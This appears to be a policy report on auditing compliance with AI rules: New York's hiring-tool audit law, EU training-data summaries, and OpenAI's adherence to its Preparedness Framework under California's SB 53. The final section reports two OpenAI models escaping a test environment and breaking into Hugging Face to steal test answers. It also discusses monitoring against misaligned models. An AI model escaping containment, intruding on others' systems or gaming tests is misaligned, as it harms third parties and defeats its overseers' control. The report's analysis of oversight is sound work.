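Employers also have a reason to keep audits private, since a low impact ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. In a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. If employers withhold bad results, the published audits will make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors in the related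 study said that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule.

Frontier developers have less discretion under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act because they cannot exempt themselves from those laws by giving a model's output less weight.

### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues examined the audits that employers and some software vendors had published. DCWP keeps no public collection of them, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers and auditors. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Some organisations had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could still see the earlier results. The team dropped one report because it disappeared before they had archived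 it properly.

Researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, or roughly ten companies. An industry report they cite says more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track job applications. These figures do not give a violation rate, because some of that software may only store applications and some of the companies may not hire in New York. But the gap is large enough that many of these companies have probably either decided that the law does not cover them or ignored it.

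The audits often revealed little about how a tool treated an employer's own applicants. Auditors may use artificial test data when they lack enough real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In some cases, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Other test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

Three-quarters of the reports used real data, but the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports seem to include results from the same analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

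Many audits also lacked basic facts. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for, which employers do not have to disclose.

The most serious gap was missing data on applicants' sex or race. In 83% of the audits, one or the other was unknown for some applicants, and auditors leave these people out of the impact ratios. The tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. If it had also rejected 50 applicants of unknown sex who were all women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If it had advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2.

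The researchers repeated this calculation for each group wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios would be below 0.8. The unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the researchers also ran the calculation assuming that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else. The figure then fell to 28%.

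Even without this adjustment, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the small share of low ratios that Wright and colleagues found, because one report can list dozens.

The yearly audit requirement may reduce the problem of null compliance. An employer that published an audit in 2023 acted as if the law covered it, so a missing 2024 audit is a stronger sign of a violation than a missing audit from an employer that never published one. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 reports from 2023 and found 13. Some of the other 12 may be missing because the employer stopped using the tool, and an audit from December 2023 would still have been less than a year old when the search ended.

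Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of these problems to employers or auditors breaking the rules. The law allowed most of the weaknesses, so even a 100% compliance rate would not have shown that the tools were fair.

### State auditors repeat the city's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, describes the audit's methods. DCI Consulting carries out bias audits under the law, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

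DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence, and how employers posted the results. Because the violations are only potential, and one company can have several, the count does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

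As with GDPR fines, a low count of problems may reflect the regulator's work more than the companies' compliance. DCWP's count alone might suggest that about 3% of these companies had a problem. But both reviews covered the same companies, so the large difference in results points to the reviewers. If all 17 problems are real, DCWP's recall was at most about 6% (1 ÷ 17).

The state auditors had access to the agency's staff and procedures, so they could also look for the reason. DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews but had not used it. It also had not consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which has the technical expertise DCWP lacks, about possible violations. DLA Piper reports that, according to the audit, these failures presumably affected more than the 32 reviews.

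The 6% figure is accurate only if the state auditors read the law correctly. DCWP has not agreed to investigate all 17 problems fully, so nobody has ruled on them. The two sets of reviewers may also have seen different documents if an employer replaced its audit between the reviews.

Two independent reviews also make it possible to estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose the city had found 10 problems and the state 17, with 5 on both lists. If the city caught the same share of all problems as it did of the state's (5 of 17), the total would be about 10 × 17 ÷ 5 = 34, including 12 on neither list. That would probably be an underestimate, because both reviewers tend to notice the most obvious problems. The method can't give a useful estimate here because the city found only one problem.

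Repeating a review also doesn't correct for how the regulator chose the companies. Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where Gerchick works, had listed employers that published audits, and DCWP took its 32 companies from those lists. Neither the city nor the state could therefore find an employer in that group that had used a covered tool without publishing an audit. To look further, the state auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that sell or use hiring tools.

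Outsiders can repeat a regulator's checks only if they know which companies it checked, and the UK's ICO has kept the companies in its cookie review secret.

### Two complaints in two years

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two about hiring tools during the audit period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and most of them did not appear in the system as complaints about hiring tools. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

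*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports that the auditors made 12 calls, of which three reached the right place. With so few calls, the true share of lost complaints could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

Lost calls can't explain why there were so few complaints. If only a quarter of complaints got through, the two received would mean about eight were made, which is still very few for a city of New York's size. A better explanation is that applicants rarely know a tool has assessed them. When an employer illegally fails to notify applicants, they also don't know they have a reason to complain.

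In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the then head of DCWP told a City Council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this. She described an "education-first" approach and said the agency had not received many complaints.

Accounts differ on whether DCWP had to wait for complaints before investigating. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive investigations but that DCWP rarely conducted them. The commissioner also has a general power to issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). If DCWP can use that power under Local Law 144, it could demand an employer's hiring procedures and see how much weight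 the employer gave a score. Null compliance would then limit researchers much more than the regulator.

### The agency's reply and the changes in 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its reviews. A demonstration could show DCWP how an employer uses a score, which a published audit does not show.

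However, DCWP would not research why it received so few complaints or set up ways to find violations without them. It also declined to investigate every problem the state auditors had identified, though it said it might review some. Its belief that non-compliance is not widespread therefore still rests on a small number of complaints and a review that probably missed most of the problems in the material it covered.

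The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reported in November 2026 that DCWP had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The firm also advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

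New legislation has done less. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change private employers' duties. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online complaint portal. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties, and the portal would help only applicants who already suspected that software had assessed them.

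## Public summaries of AI training content in the EU

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires everyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-source developers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Developers have less room to decide whether this rule covers them than employers have under New York's hiring law, which leaves that decision to the employers. The summary is meant to help copyright holders, people whose personal data a developer may have used, and others exercise their rights.

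Researchers from Mozilla and the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin have measured whether the summaries exist and how completely they fill in the official template. Nobody appears to have systematically tested whether the summaries are true.

### What developers must disclose, and when

The template comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its three sections cover general information, data sources, and how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The detail required depends on the data source.

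| Source of data | What the developer must disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Large public datasets | Names and links |
| Other public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
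| Users | Whether it trained on their data, and from which services |
| Other AI models | Which models generated the data |

A public dataset is "large" if it supplies more than 3% of the public data for any one medium, such as text or images. A company that crawled two million domains would have to list 200,000 of them by name, while a small company never has to list more than 1,000.

Developers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources. They report the amount of data only in broad ranges, and the highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). This range no longer distinguishes between many models. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a small open-source model from Hugging Face both fall into it.

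The Act requires a summary for models released since 2 August 2025 from the day they reach the EU market, and for older models by 2 August 2027. Developers of older models may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot recover the information. Since August 2026, a breach can bring a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The first search found five documents

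In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries with search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, technical reports and developers' legal pages. They found none from the first developers they checked, which were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They then used an index of open-source models to find other developers, and found four summaries in total. They also scored a Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model, which resembled the template but was not labelled as a public summary.

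The researchers scored each document on up to 242 questions, skipping any that did not apply. They gave 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient one, then multiplied each score by a weight from 1 to 25 based on how important they thought the question was. Questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness counted towards a "transparency" score, and questions about accessibility and comprehension towards "usefulness".

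| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. Separate scoring would have been a stronger test, because the second researcher had already seen the first one's scores.

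The scores do not measure compliance with the law. A summary can lose points without breaking any rule, because the researchers treated optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who disclosed more. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers judge, based on their own reading of the law, that every summary except Microsoft's "clearly" meets the AI Act's requirements.

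### How the scheme grades GPT-5.5

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's summary for that model 67.6% (C+) for transparency and 47.5% (D+) for usefulness. The public datasets section has the lowest usefulness score, 7.7%, which depends on three questions. The lab publishes only totals, but the answers below are the only ones that produce them.

| Question | Weight | Answer | Points |
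| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does every named dataset have a link? | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Could a non-expert understand the descriptions of other datasets? | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Is everything in the optional comments relevant? | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | | 3 |

The section therefore scores 3 ÷ 39, or 7.7%. OpenAI had named only Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A link to it might have raised the score to 23 ÷ 39, or 59%, though the lab would probably still have objected that the list named only one dataset.

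*Development of a Quality Assessment Framework for the AI Act's Article 53(1)(d)* explains that the AI Accountability Lab calculates the overall percentage by adding up the points from all sections and dividing by the maximum. The text of Blankvoort and colleagues' paper instead describes averaging the categories within each section and then averaging the sections. Applying that method to the published figures for GPT-5.5 would raise its grade from C+ to B for transparency (77.7%) and from D+ to C+ for usefulness (60.1%). The lab's method is defensible because it gives more weight to the questions the researchers consider most important. Still, a difference of one or two grades between developers may reflect the scoring method as much as the documents.

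Some of the faults do not depend on the weights. The template requires a list of crawled domain names, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives only categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". A news publisher cannot tell from it whether OpenAI crawled its site. This copy dates from 29 July, about a month after the version the lab graded, so OpenAI had updated the document without adding the list.

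### Eighty summaries by December

By early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). In early December, the lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded, and 46 models without one. All six large developers that had published nothing in January had at least one summary by then. The table counts the tracker's entries for those six and Microsoft.

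| Developer | Summaries found | Models listed as missing one | Transparency grades | Usefulness grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |

None of these companies got higher than a C+. The best grades went to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

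The totals of 39 out of 59 (66%) in August and 80 out of 126 (63%) in December are not compliance rates, because the numerator includes summaries that developers did not yet have to publish. A quarter of the 80 are Microsoft's, and some of those cover models from 2023, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which do not need a summary until 2027.

The denominator is also uncertain. In August the lab named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi among the Chinese companies with notable recent models, and said it had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since published summaries, but the five companies named in August are on neither of the tracker's lists. GPT-5 is on neither list either, although OpenAI released it five days after the duty took effect. If these models need summaries and have none, the true rate is lower.

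The Commission also allows one summary to cover several models if the contents would be identical and the developer lists each model. Google has published a single document for a broad "family" of models, which the lab says differ significantly. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its disclosures also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The lab counts GPT-5.6 Sol as missing a summary but acknowledges that OpenAI might not need a separate one if Sol is based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. Outsiders cannot determine this without knowing how OpenAI trained the two models.

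It can be hard to tell whether a summary even exists, because there is no official register. The lab says it found the summary pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, and that OpenAI's summary was on a general help page. In July, Maynard had found summaries for only 11 models and listed Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as having none. Some companies probably published in the following weeks, just before enforcement began, but Maynard may also have missed some documents. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a central register, which would remove this source of error.

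### The developers' reasons for delay

Blankvoort and colleagues cite a January 2026 report by the news outlet Euractiv in which Google and OpenAI said they were still working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not reply. The Commission was still assessing how the rules applied to newer models, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

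Until then, developers had described their training data in a sentence or two. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the European digital policy group Open Future, reproduces the passages in full. For GPT-5, OpenAI mentioned public information from the internet and information from partners, users, and human trainers.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's third series all came out between August and December 2025, so they needed summaries on release. The transition period, which gives older models until 2027, does not excuse their delay, though Maynard suggests that most companies without a summary were relying on it. The companies did have a year without enforcement. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the AI Office as spending that year supporting implementation and discussing compliance with developers. Blankvoort and colleagues presume that companies were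 exploiting the lack of enforcement. None of the six large developers had published a summary in January, and each had published at least one by December. This fits that explanation, but it also fits the companies' claim that they needed time to understand the rules.

Trade secrets are a more substantial objection. A developer's choice and mixture of data can affect how good its model is, and competitors could copy that mixture. The template therefore does not require exact proportions or details of licensed datasets. The final version also does not require a list of every work used, which rightsholders and campaign groups had wanted, according to slides the AI Office (2025) presented during the drafting.

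Open Future (2024) argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket reason to withhold information about training content. It later added that completed templates would reveal no meaningful secrets, because all the large developers train on much the same public data. This is a plausible guess, but developers have not published the lists of domains that could confirm it. The stronger reply is that the Commission weighed trade secrets when it wrote the template and still decided to require the main domain names. A company that disagrees with that decision is not entitled to leave the list out.

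### Whether the summaries are true

The scoring scheme has a "correctness" category, but the lab assumes an entry is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. GPT-5.5's summary scored 100% for correctness in five of its eight sections, which is not evidence that OpenAI's statements in them are true.

A false answer could even raise a company's score. Bria AI states that it trained its model only on licensed data, so most questions about other sources did not apply, and it scored 100% for transparency in every section on data sources. Its statement may well be true, but a company that had secretly crawled the web could get the same score by giving the same answers.

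OpenAI's answers about user data show how hard it can be to judge accuracy from the text alone. The company answers "no" when asked whether it trained GPT-5.5 on interactions with "the AI model", but then writes that it may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. Both answers could be accurate if "the AI model" means only GPT-5.5, which nobody outside the company could have used before it was trained. A reader who saw only the "no" could easily misunderstand it.

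OpenAI reports using public datasets of images, audio and video, but the only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, for text. If no image dataset exceeded the template's 3% threshold for a large dataset, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% each would supply only 99% of the images. The same applies to audio and video. The AI Office could ask whether OpenAI used that many datasets or left out one that it should have named.

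The AI Accountability Lab came closest to an outside test of the summaries by comparing them with lawsuits and press reports. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train its models. The lab looked for Reddit in Anthropic's summary, but the summary listed no crawled domains. The lab also found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, although the template has a section on illegal content. These comparisons found omissions but did not show that any statement in the summaries was false, and the claims in a lawsuit are only allegations.

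More specific summaries would be easier to test. Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated versions, so if a developer named the version it used, website owners could check whether it included their pages. Most developers don't name the version. Website owners can also search their server logs for the crawlers a developer lists, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. A visit to a site the developer claimed not to have crawled would contradict the summary, although it would not prove that the developer trained on the page.

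Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August. The office could compare a summary with the technical documentation that developers must keep, but the European Commission says the office will not check whether a developer used a particular work. An author who suspects that a summary conceals the use of their book would have to try something else, such as mediation or a copyright lawsuit.

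## GPT-5.3-Codex and California's rule that developers follow their own safety frameworks

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to follow a safety framework that it writes itself, whereas the European Commission decides what a training-data summary must contain. In an early test of the California rule, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of ignoring its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

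### How a promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company that promises to run a certain test before every release and then skips it may have broken the law, even though no statute requires that test.

The framework has to cover ten topics, but the developer decides how to handle each one. The topics include how the developer defines dangerous levels of capability, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, such as a model getting around oversight.

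The developer may also change the framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore drop a promise it no longer wants to keep, and for up to 30 days outsiders may be comparing its conduct with a version that no longer applies.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what a large developer says about following its framework. The good-faith exception applies only to such statements, and the committee lists no similar exception for a company's conduct. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore avoid a penalty for claiming to comply but still face one for failing to comply.

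The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework among the grounds. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The total could depend heavily on how a court counts violations. If a company uses a model for 30 days without a promised safeguard, a court might count one violation or 30, for a maximum of $1 million or $30 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

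### What OpenAI promised and what it disclosed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and lists safeguards for each. In cybersecurity, a model has High capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for the previous version.

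For High cybersecurity capability, the framework's table of capabilities, risks and safeguards lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, rather than against criminals who use the model.

OpenAI disclosed that it had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months. But the monitoring reviewed activity after it happened, and the company wrote that it did not prevent harm in the way an adequate "Safeguards Report" on internal deployment would require. OpenAI uses a Safeguards Report to assess whether its protections are sufficient.

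In a note in the same section, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The watchdog group the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had violated SB 53 because the safeguards were required and missing. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

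### Testing the two readings

The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework covers long-range autonomy separately and calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if an autonomous model is High in any category. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that rule.

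One listed way to show that a misaligned model would be safe is to show that it cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This also suggests that a company with a High model should document the model's lack of autonomy as part of meeting the requirement. On OpenAI's reading, however, the requirement never applies to a model that lacks autonomy.

OpenAI's reading also has some support. In the risk column, the description of misalignment begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the danger exists only when a model has that capability, it is reasonable to think the safeguard applies only then. The heading of the safeguards column also calls its entries "guidelines", although the disputed entry begins with "Require".

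The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which discussed the 2025 version long before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability but added "probably". Since an outside reader was unsure, OpenAI's claim of ambiguity is not absurd, though the Midas Project's reading fits the document better.

On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI probably broke its promise, because it described its monitoring as inadequate for this purpose. But OpenAI did not publish how many staff used the model, so outsiders cannot confirm that the internal deployment was "large-scale". OpenAI might also have relied on other evidence in an internal report, such as tests suggesting that the model was not misaligned.

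On OpenAI's reading, whether it complied depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Outside evidence was mixed. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours, but the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of long, multi-stage attacks.

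OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because the model had not demonstrated it. The two abilities overlap, since the framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough steps, without human direction, to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. A model that can automate a whole attack on a well-defended target would seem to have much of that autonomy already. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards too.

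This is still only a potential violation. It is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February. If the framework was only a voluntary policy, breaching it would not violate the duty to comply, although a false statement about it might violate the ban on misleading statements.

### A new framework and a state lawsuit

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI is also keeping the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which it says sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

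The new document describes the middle of its three levels of cybersecurity risk in almost the same words as the old High threshold, but it doesn't require any specific safeguard at that level. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that keep risk within "acceptable levels", and OpenAI decides what is appropriate and acceptable. If the company released GPT-5.3-Codex under this document, the Midas Project couldn't accuse it of breaking a specific promise. The Midas Project could argue that the older promises still count, because OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", but that argument is weaker than pointing to a missing safeguard.

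In July, two other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (2026) reports that the models worked independently for days. OpenAI could hardly argue that these newer models lacked autonomy, but the incident does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

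Critics also asked whether these models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought they had, but he acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough.

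OpenAI then had to apply the same promise to a newer model, Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. The company paused many of the model's workloads but continued some training and testing under its strictest security rules. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this kept the promise, because the promise allows development to resume once OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards. The 2025 framework also stated that OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. On 18 August, the company still described an update as future work. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

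In February, California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation. The office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

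The state presents the lawsuit as a case about cybersecurity incidents. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal concept much older than SB 53. A court could therefore rule on it without deciding how to interpret the Preparedness Framework. But an investigator with a subpoena can demand the internal reports and usage figures that outsiders lacked in February.

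### Checking a framework one promise at a time

The February dispute suggests a general method for checking whether a developer follows its framework:

1. Save a dated copy of the framework and find the version that applied when the company acted.
2. List each promise separately, with the event that triggers it, the action it requires and any deadline.
3. Look for public evidence, such as system cards, statements by the company, outside tests and news reports.
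4. Mark each promise as met, broken or undecidable. If the answer depends on how one reads the wording, record the answer for each reading.

The table applies these steps to six promises in the Preparedness Framework, using what OpenAI published about GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Promise | Public evidence | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish what was tested and the results for each tracked risk | The system card covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Met |
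| Describe the safeguards for a High model | The system card has a long section on them | Met |
| Work with outside evaluators if OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted | Four outside organisations tested the model | Met |
| Have High-standard safeguards against misuse before release | Several layers of protection, but testers found ways around them | Undecidable |
| Have High-standard security controls | A general description | Undecidable |
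| Have High-standard safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | OpenAI considered its monitoring inadequate for this purpose | Probably broken on the Midas Project's reading, undecidable on OpenAI's |

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's misuse safeguards is public, but it doesn't settle whether the company followed its own framework. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat one part of the protections and found six methods that worked on every test example. The UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI published these failures but judged the overall protection sufficient, citing other layers such as account bans. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the full report behind its judgement is confidential.

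On OpenAI's reading, the share of these six promises it kept could be anywhere from 50% (3 out of 6) to 100%. If it broke the misalignment promise, the upper limit falls to 83% (5 out of 6). Even an exact figure would be of little use by itself, because publishing test results would count as much as preventing a model from sabotaging its developer. The promise about outside evaluators also raises the score, although OpenAI could hardly have broken it because the company decides when the promise applies.

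Promises with numerical limits are easier to check. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a 2025 framework in which xAI said it would not deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. An outsider can conclude that xAI broke its promise unless the framework contains that exception. The release could not have violated SB 53, which was not yet in force.

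Gallagher also describes a less clear case at Google, which had promised new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had done additional ones. The increase seems large enough to trigger the promise. But if Google did additional evaluations and did not publish them, nobody outside the company can confirm that it kept the promise.

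Gallagher writes for a newsletter that presents the Midas Project's own findings, so her cases lean towards suspected failures. A fair estimate of how often companies keep their promises would have to include the routine promises that nobody complains about.

### What scores of frameworks measure

Several groups have scored the frameworks themselves. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, then at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

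They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

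The ceiling is good evidence that companies could promise more than they do, since at least one competitor has already made each promise it includes. It may be slightly too high, because taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion tends to pick scores that the raters set too generously. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

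The low scores partly reflect vague language. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a stronger argument about OpenAI's framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

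A high score shows that a company made detailed promises, not that it kept them. A company that promises an annual audit and never commissions one would get the same score as a company that carries it out, and a company that scores 8% could still comply fully with its framework. Scores and compliance might even move in opposite directions, because demanding promises are harder to keep. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks, with 33 indicators in six areas, but even a broad index needs evidence of a company's conduct to show that the company kept its promises.

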